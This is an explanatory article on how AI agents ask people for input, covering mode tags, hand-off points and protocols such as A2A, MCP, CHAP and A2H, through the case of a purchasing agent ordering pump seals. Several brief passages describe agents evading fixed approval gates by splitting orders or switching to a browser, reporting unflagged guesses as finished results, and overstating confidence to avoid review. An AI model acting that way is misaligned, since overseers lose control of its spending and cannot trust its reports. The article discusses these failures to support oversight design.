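# How AI agents show that they need human input: labelled responses, hand-off points and the timing of questions

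## What mode tags and hand-off points are

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps using tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a company's ordering system. Sooner or later it reaches a step that requires a fact, a preference or a permission that only a person can supply. A *mode tag* is a label, machine-readable or visible to the user, that identifies the agent's output as a progress update, a question, an approval request, a refusal or a finished result. A *hand-off point* is a defined moment at which the agent stops, wholly or in part, and a named person must supply something.

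Suppose the maintenance manager of a bottling plant tells a purchasing agent to order twelve replacement seals for the filling pumps, but doesn't give the latest acceptable delivery date. The agent finds one supplier that charges 600 euros and delivers in three weeks, and another that charges 900 euros and delivers in four days. The right choice depends on when the pumps need the seals. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) use nearly the same case, a purchase with an unstated maximum lead time, and point out that the answer may be in the records of earlier orders. The agent can therefore search those records before asking anyone. Assume that it has searched and found nothing.

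### Five responses to a missing fact

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents carry out everyday tasks along 23 "axes", which three of the authors and three language models derived from 408 recorded runs. One axis concerns missing information, and its five labels classify what the purchasing agent can do next, as follows.

| Response | What the purchasing agent does | What the manager learns |
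|---|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks for the latest delivery date and prepares no order until the reply comes | The date is open and the order depends on it |
| Proceeds and asks | Drafts the 600-euro order and asks in the same message whether three weeks is soon enough | The date is open, and a draft exists |
| Proceeds with a flagged assumption | Places the 600-euro order and states that it took three weeks to be acceptable | The agent guessed, and what it guessed |
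| Proceeds with an unflagged assumption | Places the 600-euro order and reports it as done | Nothing about the gap |
| Omits the dependent part | Sends a list of suitable seals with prices, places no order and gives no reason | Nothing, unless the manager notices that the order is missing |

A judge assigns the label by finding the first missing fact that could change the result and checking how the agent first responds to that gap. If several labels fit, the judge uses the first that applies in this order: a question that holds up the work, a question sent along with content, a flagged assumption, and last, an unsupported guess or an unexplained omission. Using one label per run can hide a later guess. An agent that asks about the delivery date and later guesses the material of the seals still counts as an agent that asks. A separate axis records whether questions come before or after the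 first substantive deliverable. This timing matters for purchases because a question about the date is much less useful once the order has gone out.

The table does not rank the options. If the supplier accepts free cancellations for a week, a flagged assumption may suit the manager better than a stalled order. An unflagged assumption is hard to defend in any situation, but it is common. In the AgentHabit profiles, most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often left them unstated.

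### The same output with and without a tag

The sentence "Twelve seals, 600 euros, delivery in three weeks" describes a proposed order if it is tagged "approval request" and an order already placed if it is tagged "finished result". An added line such as "assumed: three weeks is soon enough" shows the manager which part to check. Without these labels, the manager has to infer from the wording whether money has been spent and whether anybody settled the date. This is hard because a guess and a checked fact are worded the same way, so an untagged guess looks like a finished result. Song and colleagues give the example of a traveller who relies on public transport and books accommodation from an agent's travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

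Some work software already requires agents to label their messages. Linear's *Developing the Agent Interaction*, a guide for developers whose agents work inside the company's issue tracker, lists five types: a thought, an elicitation (a request for clarification or confirmation), an action, a response and an error. A response means the work is complete or a final result is available. Linear's server rejects messages whose form does not match their type.

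The server can check only the form of a message, though, so it accepts a guess that the purchasing agent sends as a response. None of the five types marks an assumption either, so an agent has to flag one in the text of the message, where the manager might miss it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft open protocol for recording work that people and agents share, deliberately leaves labels for claims, such as "Assumption" or "Gap", to optional extensions or to the organisation that deploys it. A message-type tag therefore makes a question visible, but a flagged assumption is visible only where someone has added a label for it.

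### Three things called "mode"

The word "mode" is ambiguous because people in this field use it for the type of a message, the state of a task and the operating mode of an agent.

A mode tag records the *type of a message*, which applies to one output, while the *task state* applies to the whole job and changes as the job progresses. In Linear's software, a session is pending, active, in error, awaiting input, complete or stale, and the software sets this state from the last message the agent sent. Under this rule, a session can contain an open question without being marked as awaiting input. If the purchasing agent asks about the date and then reports that it is comparing freight costs, the last message is an action, so the session would seem to count as active again, and a manager scanning a list of states would have no reason to check it.

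The *operating mode* is a setting that determines how much the agent may do without review. *Choose a permission mode*, from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes six modes. In Manual mode, the agent can read without asking but must ask before doing anything else. Another mode also lets it edit files without asking. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. A mode for isolated machines skips nearly all checks. Shahid and colleagues use "mode" in a related sense, for the stages of shadow, trial and production through which an organisation can evaluate a new agent before its outputs affect anything real.

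All three apply to the purchasing agent at once. It may be in an operating mode that lets it draft orders but not place them, its task may be waiting for input, and its latest message may be a question. People make mistakes when they infer one of these from another. A manager who believes the agent can only draft orders will take "order ready" for a proposal, but if a colleague has switched the agent to a mode that lets it buy, the seals could already be on their way. Aviation researchers call this error mode confusion when pilots misjudge what their autopilot has been set to do.

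### Questions, approval requests and escalations

Agents also make different kinds of requests to people. A *clarification question* asks for missing information, such as the date by which the pumps need the seals. An *approval request* asks for permission to take an action the agent has already chosen, such as placing the 600-euro order. An *escalation* passes the task or a decision to a person because the agent cannot settle it or is not allowed to. For example, if the only supplier able to deliver this week is not on the company's approved list, the agent sends the case to the head of purchasing, who has the authority to make an exception.

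*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for messages from agents to people that links each kind of message to how fully the agent must stop and what reply it expects.

- A permission request halts the agent at once and takes "allow" or "deny" as an answer.
- A clarification pauses the current thread of work while the person picks among options.
- A "solicitation" also pauses the agent, until the person supplies a missing item such as a file or an access key. In the terms used above this is a clarification question as well.
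- A notification stops nothing and needs no reply.

Under the protocol, an agent contacts a person when its confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, when the action has irreversible effects, or when it keeps repeating steps without making progress. In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs a faulty online service in a simulated setting. It cannot tell which of two configuration files is live, so it asks an engineer to choose. After the repair, it asks him in a separate message for permission to restart the production system. The paper reports no measurements of how well the protocol works.

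Keeping approval requests separate from questions is useful because approving an action doesn't supply missing information. A manager who clicks "approve" under the 600-euro order has given permission but has not said when the pumps need the seals, and may not have noticed that anyone needed to know. Claude Code's settings reflect this difference. The permission mode determines which approval requests reach the user, but according to Anthropic, no mode auto-approves the tool the agent uses to ask the user questions, not even the mode that skips the other checks. This seems right, because a person can give permission in advance but can't answer a question that hasn't been asked yet.

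Escalations are easy to lose, because an agent that declines to decide can look like an agent that has crashed. Shahid and colleagues therefore require that a principled "I should not decide this" be distinguishable from silence, timeout, failure and output of low confidence. Their example is a refund. An agent proposes a credit above a policy limit and asks for review; the reviewer changes the amount, which now exceeds a second limit, and the case goes to another reviewer as well. If the software stores only the final credit, nobody can later tell why two people had to look at it. (CHAP also uses "handoff" for the transfer of active work between participants, e.g. at a change of shift. A hand-off point in the sense used here always ends with a person who must supply something.)

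A hand-off point need not stop the whole task. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent with an open question can continue with work that does not depend on the answer, such as extracting suppliers' prices or computing the full landed cost of each offer. It can also keep searching old records, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the person gets to it.

### Asking too little and asking too much

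An agent can ask too little or too much. It asks too little when it settles something that only the person could settle. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that language models given an underspecified query often commit to one interpretation and return confidently wrong answers. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites two earlier tests. One found an "under-clarification bias" in all ten models it covered, and the bias grew worse as the dialogue grew longer. In the other, agents tended to invent a missing tool argument instead of asking for it. A delivery date is one such argument, since the agent can fill in that field of the ordering form with any plausible date.

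This error harms whoever relies on the result. A log that counts placed orders will record a success even if the cheaper seals arrive after the pumps have failed, when the filling line has stopped, the shift is idle and the manager has to explain why.

The opposite fault is asking too much. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with details removed from the instructions, marks an agent down for repeating a question, for asking about something the instructions already state, and for asking three or more questions that improve the result too little to justify their number. The purchasing agent would make the second mistake if it asked how many seals to order. Unnecessary questions take up the person's time and attention. They may also delay other work, since people increasingly oversee several agents at once. Wang and colleagues show two coding agents paused for the same person, one asking which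 time zone defines a business day and the other asking whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While the person deals with a question that an agent could have answered from the records, a question that needs a human answer waits.

Correcting a model's tendency to guess can make it ask unnecessary questions. When Li and colleagues tried to correct guessing by prompting alone, the models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

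### Origins in mixed-initiative interfaces and adjustable autonomy

Programs had to choose between acting and asking long before language models existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read incoming e-mail in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below a lower threshold, filled in the calendar if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. The thresholds changed with the circumstances, so the more absorbed the user was in other work, the higher the probability had to be before LookOut acted on its own. If it could not work out a day for the meeting, it opened the relevant week and left the rest to the user, which Horvitz called "doing less" but doing it correctly.

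LookOut had an easier job than the purchasing agent in one respect, because a wrong guess only left an unwanted calendar window on the screen. It was mainly unsure whether the user wanted help at all. The purchasing agent knows what the manager wants but doesn't know one of the constraints on it, and if it guesses wrong, it makes a bad purchase.

Research on adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies its own independence and passes decisions to people when that seems worthwhile, also addressed what to do when a person does not reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, report work from the early 2000s on Electric Elves, a system that served a research group for more than six months. Each researcher had a software proxy named Friday, which could reschedule meetings or order lunch. Friday was often uncertain about its user's plans but could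 not keep interrupting to ask. Handing control to the user once and then waiting failed badly, because the user might be out of reach while colleagues sat in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues replaced this with a planned sequence, in which Friday might try to decide alone, then announce a delay to gain time, then hand the decision to the user. The purchasing agent could do something similar by reserving the seals with both suppliers for two days while it waits for an answer.

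LookOut's thresholds help only if the program's estimate of its own uncertainty is sound. Tests are needed to establish whether today's agents can make such estimates and ask at the right moments. Even a well-timed question achieves little if the person overlooks it or answers carelessly. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still contains unresolved problems. A protocol such as CHAP can record who approved an order and on what information, but Shahid and colleagues leave it to organisations and regulators to decide whether such a record meets any standard of accountability. If the seals come too late, the recorded approval might show that the manager made the decision, or only that the manager signed off on a date the agent had guessed.

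## How requests for human input are built into protocols and tools

A protocol specification defines the messages that an agent and the software around it can exchange. It can show that a question can reach a person and that the answer can get back to the agent, but not that any agent asks at the right moment, because a model or a developer decides whether to send the question.

Protocols also differ in who asks and how the question reaches a person. When nobody has given a latest delivery date for the twelve pump seals, either the purchasing agent or the supplier's ordering software can ask the manager for one, directly or through another agent.

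### Agent2Agent: tasks that pause and resume

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol through which one agent (the client) gives work to another (the server), often at a different company. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, the client has no access to the server's tools, memory, model or plan. It gets a task ID, the states through which the task passes and a card that describes the server. The server therefore has to signal a need for human input through the task state or a message attached to it.

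Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a developer's reference for version 1 of the protocol, lists nine states.

| State | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the task | Neither |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | Neither |
| Input required | The agent needs more input from the user to proceed | Interrupted |
| Auth required | The agent needs authentication to proceed | Interrupted |
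| Completed | The task finished successfully | Terminal |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | Terminal |
| Canceled | Someone stopped the task before completion | Terminal |
| Rejected | The agent decided not to do the task, at the start or later | Terminal |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | Neither |

A terminal state ends the task, and a client that tries to subscribe to further updates gets an error. An interrupted task keeps its ID and history and can continue once the input arrives. By default, a call returns only when the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state, so the client needs to check which one it is to tell a request for input from a final result.

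Suppose the maintenance manager works through an office assistant, itself an agent, which passes purchases on to the purchasing agent.

1. The assistant sends the order for twelve seals. The purchasing agent's server creates a task with an ID and sets it to submitted, then to working.
2. The agent finds the two offers but no delivery date. It sets the task to input-required and attaches the question "By what date do the pumps need the seals?" The assistant's call returns.
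3. The assistant shows the question to the manager, who answers "16 October", a week away.
4. The assistant sends this date in a new message with the same task ID, and the task goes back to working.
5. The agent buys from the supplier that delivers in four days for 900 euros, attaches the confirmation and sets the task to completed.

The task ID in step 4 identifies the task that the message belongs to. It is optional in messages from the client. If the assistant leaves it out, nothing in the message ties "16 October" to the seals, although a separate context ID can still place the message in the right conversation.

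The protocol doesn't verify that a person answered. Every message from client to server has the role "user", so an assistant that makes up a date sends the same kind of message as one that passes on the manager's words. AG2's *Advanced*, a documentation page for the AG2 agent framework, includes code for relaying a request for input. When the server sends a request, the client runs a function supplied by the developer and continues the same turn with whatever the function returns. In the sample code, the function waits for somebody to type. The question doesn't appear in the text of the final response, so a manager who reads only that text won't see that the agent asked anything.

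The states also don't separate all the kinds of request people have to deal with. A clarification question such as "By what date?" and an approval request such as "May I spend 900 euros?" both put the task in "input-required", and only the attached text distinguishes them. "Rejected" covers both an agent that can't do the task and one that won't. It is also a poor fit for an escalation because it is a terminal state, and escalated work should continue under somebody else's authority.

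Auth-required is for missing credentials. Under A2A's specification of May 2025, an agent that needs a login for another system mid-task should move the task to this state and describe what it needs in the status message. If the purchasing agent has passed the order to the supplier's own agent, and that agent needs access to the plant's customer account, each task in the chain can pause until the request reaches the manager. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification explicitly leaves undefined what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone revokes it. A manager who signs in so the agent can order twelve seals may therefore also give it access to the account for every later purchase. AGNTCY has an interest in stressing this gap because it develops identity software meant to fill it, but the gap affects any developer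 who uses the state without adding their own rules.

Different versions of A2A also name the states differently. Version 1.0 changed "working" to TASK_STATE_WORKING and renamed the other states in the same way, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's list of changes. Shahid and colleagues report that in June 2026 the TypeScript toolkit for A2A still followed version 0.3, while the Python toolkit followed 1.0. A program connecting the two has to translate the state names, or it may fail to recognise a pause.

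### Model Context Protocol: return the question and repeat the call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. The server offers the tools, such as a supplier's ordering function, and the client is the application in which the agent runs. Here the server asks the question, which MCP calls an *elicitation*. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), part of the MCP specification of 28 July 2026, sets out the exchange. A purchase of the seals would proceed as follows.

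1. The client calls the supplier's ordering function for twelve seals and gives no delivery date.
2. The server returns an `InputRequiredResult`, which holds the question and, if the server wants one, a sealed string called the request state. The first call is now over.
3. The client shows the question to the manager, who enters 16 October.
4. The client makes the same call again under a new ID, with the answer and the unchanged request state attached.
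5. The server places the order and returns a complete result.

The message in step 2 could look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "delivery": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "By what date must the twelve seals arrive?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
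            "latest_date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
          },
          "required": ["latest_date"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "(sealed string)"
}
```

The server doesn't need to remember anything between the two calls, because the request state holds all the information it needs. Because the server relies on this string, an attacker has a reason to alter it. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers are to treat the string as untrusted and protect it cryptographically where it affects permissions or business logic. Servers should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original call in the protected string, so that nobody can attach a confirmation for twelve seals to an order for 1,200. These measures don't stop the client from sending the same confirmed call twice, so a supplier has to check for duplicates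 itself to avoid shipping 24 seals instead of twelve.

In this design, the server can request only the information its own function needs, and it detects a gap only if the agent leaves the field empty. If the purchasing agent fills in a plausible but invented date, the supplier's server receives a complete order and nothing triggers a request.

#### Forms, web pages and secrets

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* defines two ways to ask a person a question. In one, *form mode*, the client displays a simple form with text, numbers, yes-or-no fields or lists of choices. The person must be able to review and change the answers before they are sent. The server may supply default values, and clients that support defaults should fill them in beforehand. This saves typing, but if a default is the agent's own guess, such as a date three weeks away, a person who presses "Submit" without checking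 confirms that guess.

In *URL mode*, the client shows the manager which site a web page belongs to and asks for consent to open it. The manager then deals with that site directly, and the client sees only the address. Servers must use this mode for passwords, access keys, payment credentials and other secrets that grant access or authorise transactions. Answers typed into a form pass through the client, so they could end up in its logs or in the language model's input, and other servers along the way might see them. The supplier may therefore ask for the delivery date in a form but has to send the manager to a payment page for the company's card number.

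The client reports one of three replies. *Accept* means the person submitted the form or agreed to open the page. *Decline* means the person explicitly refused. *Cancel* means the person dismissed the request without choosing, for instance by closing the window or pressing Escape. The Model Context Protocol specification suggests offering alternatives after a decline and asking again later after a cancel. In the seals example, a decline may mean the manager doesn't want this supplier, while a cancel may mean only that a phone call interrupted them.

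In URL mode, "accept" means only that the manager agreed to open the payment page, which they may have left half filled in. To check whether they finished, the client repeats the call, and the server then either completes the order or requests the input again. Neither mode has a built-in reply for "I don't know, ask the shift leader", so unless the form includes that option, a manager who doesn't know the date has to decline, cancel or guess.

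#### What changed in July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), from the November 2025 version, already included form mode and URL mode. The new version changes how the server's questions reach the client. Previously, as Körbächer explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a server could ask the client a question while the original call stayed open. This worked poorly when a person took a long time to answer, and for services that keep no memory of a session between calls. In the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), the head of product at the database company Supabase writes that its server could not easily ask users anything for this reason. He expects the new pattern to let its tools confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before they act. This is a supplier's statement of plans at a product launch,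 so it illustrates a use for the design but is not evidence of its effects.

A second change, described in Model Context Protocol's (2026) post on the release candidate, is that a server may now send the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client. Earlier versions only recommended this. Users should therefore see only prompts related to something they or their agent started. The drawback is that a supplier who runs out of seals an hour after the order can't ask the manager about it through MCP until the client's next call.

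Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the remaining differences. Every result must now have a type, either "complete" or "input_required", which is in effect a mode tag. If an older server leaves the type out, the client must treat the result as complete. The new version also drops the notice that told clients when someone had finished on an external page, since clients can find this out by repeating the call. Long-running tasks have moved into an optional extension, which has its own message for sending input to a running task.

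A server must not send an elicitation to a client that hasn't declared support for it. Two managers with the same agent and supplier could therefore be treated differently, with only one seeing the question because the other's application can't display it.

### Agent Client Protocol: showing who asks

The Agent Client Protocol connects an agent to the program its user works in, typically a code editor. According to Agent Client Protocol (2026), the protocol's rules for elicitation became stable on 24 July 2026. They take their two modes and three replies from MCP. The agent itself makes the request, so the purchasing agent would send the date form straight to the manager's program and report that it requires action. When the manager submits the date, the program returns "accept" with the answer, and the agent reports that it is running again without anyone having to repeat a call.

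The protocol requires the client to identify clearly the agent requesting the information. MCP has a similar rule for the requesting server. A person who oversees several agents needs the name to know which job the question belongs to and to judge whether the asker should have the answer. Both rules apply when an agent forwards a question from a supplier's server. The manager's program can identify only the agent, so the agent has to say in the text of its question that the supplier wants the date.

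The Agent Client Protocol also separates a user's choice from a software failure more strictly than MCP does. Its clients should return an error if they can't display a form, because "decline" and "cancel" report what a user chose. MCP lists a browser that failed to load as an example of "cancel", so if the manager's browser crashes, the supplier's server may receive only a report that someone dismissed the question.

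In Linear's issue tracker, the last message sets the state of a session. Under the Agent Client Protocol, the state depends on whether the main work can continue. An agent that asks about a date and compares freight costs while it waits still counts as running. It reports that it requires action once it can do nothing more without the date. The state is accurate, but a manager who looks only at states will miss the open question. The client tracks each request and can list them separately.

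### CHAP and A2H: messages meant for people

A2A and MCP let agents ask people for input, but that isn't their main purpose. CHAP (draft version 0.2, June 2026) and A2H (February 2026) are designed around communication between agents and people.

In CHAP, Shahid and colleagues give approval, rejection, override, abstention and escalation each a message of its own. An agent that abstains declares a category of abstention, so a later reader can tell why it stepped back as well as that it did. For questions in the middle of a task, CHAP has the *whisper*: a narrow question with typed options, a deadline, and a default that applies if the deadline passes. The authors distinguish it from a review, because no finished piece of work exists yet, and from a chat, because the answer can take only certain forms. A purchase under CHAP might run like this:

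1. The manager assigns the order to the purchasing agent.
2. The agent whispers: "Do the pumps need the seals within a week, or is three weeks soon enough?" It sets four o'clock as the deadline and, as the default, a two-day reservation with both suppliers.
3. The manager picks "within a week". The agent drafts the 900-euro order and requests a review.
4. The manager approves the draft or changes it.
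5. If the fast supplier is not on the approved list, the agent abstains, gives lack of authority as the category, and escalates to the head of purchasing.

CHAP stores each accepted message in an evidence log. The operating mode also affects what happens to the order. In shadow mode, the software records the agent's order but doesn't deliver it, so the company can compare it with what a human buyer did. In trial mode, orders can go out, but somebody reviews every one. In production mode, company policy determines which orders need a review. Shahid and colleagues sketch a rule for promoting an agent from one mode to the next. It requires, among other things, no critical incidents, a human sign-off and an abstention rate within an expected band. An agent that almost never abstains would therefore fail, as would one that always does. Shahid and colleagues leave the numbers to each organisation.

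The same group has written two implementations of CHAP, and both pass the same set of technical tests. This is good evidence that two programs can exchange the messages, but the draft has no data on whether people answer whispers in time.

Liang and colleagues add a step for finding the person, whom the other protocols treat as already known. In A2H, each person has a "Human Card" in a registry, listing their role, areas of expertise, current availability and addresses in services such as Slack or e-mail. The purchasing agent would search for someone available with the tag "pump maintenance", find the manager, and send a clarification that appears in Slack as two buttons, "within a week" and "within three weeks". After the manager clicks one, the agent sends a separate permission request for the 900-euro order. The search is a weakness because, when the manager is busy, it may return an available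 colleague with the same tag, who may know a lot about pumps but not when these ones are due for repair.

An A2H agent can wait for a reply in two ways. For permissions and urgent clarifications, it stays loaded and keeps checking for a reply, which ties up computing resources. For less urgent requests, it saves its state, shuts down and restarts when the reply arrives. The missing items an agent may request include access keys, which MCP does not allow in forms. A2H as described has no separate channel for secrets, so an engineer who answers in Slack may leave a working key in the message history.

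### Question tools and planning modes in coding agents

Coding agents mostly handle questions inside a single product. Claude Code, for example, has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which the model can use to send the user a question with a few suggested answers. The user picks one or types a different answer. The model calls this tool like any other and receives the user's answer as the result.

Claude Code also has a planning mode, in which the agent may read and search but has to present a plan before it changes anything. OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor have planning modes too, and the agent can ask questions in them before it starts to write. If the purchasing agent worked this way, it would compare the suppliers, ask when the pumps need the seals, and then present a plan to buy from the second supplier for 900 euros, with delivery in four days. It would place the order only after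 the manager accepted the plan.

Planning modes bring questions forward to when a changed answer requires the least rework. They help less with gaps that appear only during the work, for instance when the chosen supplier turns out to have eight seals in stock. A plan can also contain an unmarked guess. If the agent has not asked about the date, the plan still reads "delivery in three weeks", and the manager has to notice that the date is a guess.

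Frameworks for building agents let the developer choose where a run stops for human input. In LangGraph, which represents an agent as a graph of program steps, the developer calls a function named `interrupt` where a person should come in. The framework saves the state of the run and stops. The run can continue hours later, possibly on another machine, once somebody supplies an answer. For the seals, the developer might put the interrupt just before the purchase. The agent compares the offers, then the run stops and the manager sees the 600-euro order. The manager types "too late, we need them by 16 October", and the function returns this text to the program.

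When LangGraph resumes after this pause, it runs the interrupted step again from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped. If that step reserved the seals before asking, the agent reserves them a second time. MCP's repeated call creates the same risk, and in both designs the developer has to make sure that running the step twice has no more effect than running it once.

### Fixed gates and pauses that the model chooses

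An interrupt in the code can show the manager the same message as a question tool called by the model, but the two fail in different ways. A *fixed gate* is a stop that a developer has written into the program, such as an approval for every order above 500 euros. It fires for every such order, however confident the model is, but it covers only the needs the developer foresaw. It stops the 600-euro order and requests approval for the spending, but it doesn't ask when the pumps need the seals, because nobody thought of that when writing the rule. It also stops the routine order of cleaning fluid that the manager has approved every month for two years.

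A model that can choose when to pause can ask for input in situations that no developer foresaw. It may notice that the two offers differ in delivery time, that the instruction doesn't mention delivery time, and that the choice depends on it. It may also miss the problem, or notice it and guess instead of asking. Even when the model has a question tool, nothing in the code guarantees that it will ask.

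Several designs combine fixed approval rules with confidence thresholds. A2H uses a confidence threshold alongside a list of actions that always require approval. MCP lets a tool's owner decide when approval is required, as Supabase plans to do for costs and deletions. The owner is often the right person to decide, since a supplier knows which orders can't be returned, but the supplier knows nothing about the plant's pumps. Shahid and colleagues give a sample rule for reviews in production mode. Highly critical tasks get a full review. Other tasks get a full review if the agent's reported confidence is under 0.70, a spot check if it is from 0.70 to just under 0.85, and only sampling or no review above that. Although the thresholds are fixed, the level of review for most orders depends on a number that the model reports about itself. CHAP doesn't claim that this number means the same thing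 for different models. An agent that is wrongly sure of the three-week delivery date would report 0.9 and avoid both a full review and a spot check.

Fixed gates also control only the actions they are attached to. An agent that is not allowed to place an order above 500 euros can place two orders of 300. If it also controls a web browser, it can buy from the supplier's online shop without using the ordering function that has the gate. AGNTCY describes the general problem that an agent with a legitimate objective can find an illegitimate way to reach it, and that permissions leave this way open when they belong to the agent as a whole instead of to the task. A gate on the company's payment account would be harder to avoid than one in the agent's program, because every purchase has to go through the account.

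For the seals, a sensible arrangement would use both a fixed approval step at the point of payment and a question tool for situations the rule's author did not foresee. The approval step limits the damage when the model fails to ask.

### When nobody answers

A hand-off point depends on a person replying, but that person may be on holiday, asleep or busy. Designs differ in how they handle a missing reply.

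| Design | What waits | What happens without a reply |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | The task, in an interrupted state | The developer has to decide |
| MCP | Nothing on the server, apart from state it chooses to keep | The request state should expire |
| Agent Client Protocol | The agent's blocked work, with the request open | The agent has to fall back, retry or fail safely |
| CHAP whisper | The agent, until the deadline | The default takes effect |
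| A2H | The agent, or its saved state | The message format has no field for a deadline or a default |
| LangGraph interrupt | The saved run | The run stays paused until someone resumes it |

The simplest behaviour is to wait without limit, which is easy to overlook because a paused task produces no error. A2A at least lets a client list all tasks in a given state and see when each entered it, so a company could search every morning for questions older than a day. *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows*, a post on a developer's blog, advises setting a time limit on input-required and then failing the task or escalating it. Escalation is better for the seals, because the shift leader probably knows when the pumps are due, and if the task fails, nobody has ordered anything.

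Under MCP, servers may not assume that the client will answer or call again. The specification recommends a short expiry, which protects against misuse of an old confirmation but can also cut off people who answer slowly. If a manager fills in the form at six in the evening, the request may have expired at five, and the agent then has to restart the call. An answer can also arrive after someone has stopped the work. The Agent Client Protocol advises agents not to resume cancelled work because of a late answer. In this example, that prevents the agent from buying a second set of seals if the manager has meanwhile bought some by telephone.

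A default answer lets the agent continue without a reply, and its quality depends on what the default does. Reserving the seals with both suppliers for two days costs little and leaves the decision open. If the default is to place the 600-euro order, the agent does at four o'clock what it would have done by guessing, except that the manager has had a chance to object and can see afterwards which assumption took effect. Treating silence as consent would defeat the purpose of an approval request. Treating it as refusal is safer for the company's money, but not ordering also has consequences, as the users of Electric Elves found. If the manager stays silent for long enough, the pumps run out of working seals whichever rule the developer chose, so the only useful default is to take the question to somebody else in time.

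## What developers' published rules tell models about asking

When a model can choose whether to pause, its choice depends partly on how its developer trained it. A *model specification* is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, though there is little independent guidance on writing them. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are two long examples, and both companies use them in training.

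Both texts describe intended behaviour. OpenAI concedes in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar warning about Claude. Only tests can show whether the models ask when their developers want them to.

OpenAI published the 2025 edition of its Model Spec on 27 October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the rules around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces. The commentator thezvi reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Several examples from 2025 reappear in the new text. Anthropic's constitution dates from January 2026, when eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution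 With ‘Claude’s Constitution’* (2026) reported its release.

### OpenAI: safe guesses within an agreed scope

Under the 2025 edition, a model that is unsure what the user wants should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and skip trivial questions. The purchasing agent therefore has no reason to ask whether the seals should be new or used.

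Agents have to be more careful, because their guesses turn into actions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes them as filling in missing details on their own while controlling their effects on the outside world. When goals are unclear, OpenAI wants an agent to minimise the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. The agent should lean towards asking before any potentially costly step if an instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want, if the user may have made a mistake, or if the instruction's origin is doubtful. For example, an order for 1,200 seals from a plant that always buys twelve would probably be a mistake.

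Most of the rules on pausing fall under what OpenAI calls the *scope of autonomy*, a shared understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop for clarification or approval. A product can fix the scope in advance, as when a user of a coding tool switches on automatic edits, or the agent can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent lists the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, says it will assume non-stop flights, and asks whether this is right.

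The purchasing agent could do the same in one message. It would ask to spend up to 1,000 euros on twelve seals, give tonight as the deadline for ordering, and state its assumption that delivery in three weeks is soon enough. The manager can then correct the delivery date and approve the spending in one reply. But as with a pre-filled form, a manager who checks only the price may approve the assumption without reading it.

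Once the user has agreed to a scope, the agent must keep to it, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If it needs a wider scope, it has to ask. According to thezvi, the 2026 edition adds that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. Splitting a 600-euro order in two to stay below a 500-euro approval limit seems to be an example of this.

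OpenAI also recommends storing the scope as a record that software can check, with suggested fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. The record has no field for assumptions, which would have to go into the free text. Software could block an order that costs too much, but it could not easily detect that the delivery date was a guess.

Even within scope, the agent should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, ideally ones it can undo itself without making extra work for the user. Before an irreversible step, it should consider a backup or a trial run, and it should document what it does.

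#### What the examples ask for

OpenAI's examples show more precisely when it wants its models to ask a question. The e-mail case below comes from the 2025 edition. The others are in the 2026 edition, as described by Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* and thezvi.

| Situation | What the model should do |
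|---|---|
| A user compares job offers and has mentioned wanting predictable hours | Use that priority, show that it is doing so, and let the user correct it |
| A user wants old promotional e-mails deleted and unread newsletters cancelled | Offer to archive the e-mails instead, and show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing |
| A user orders pad Thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a peanut allergy | Find a restaurant, then ask before ordering whether to add a note about the allergy |
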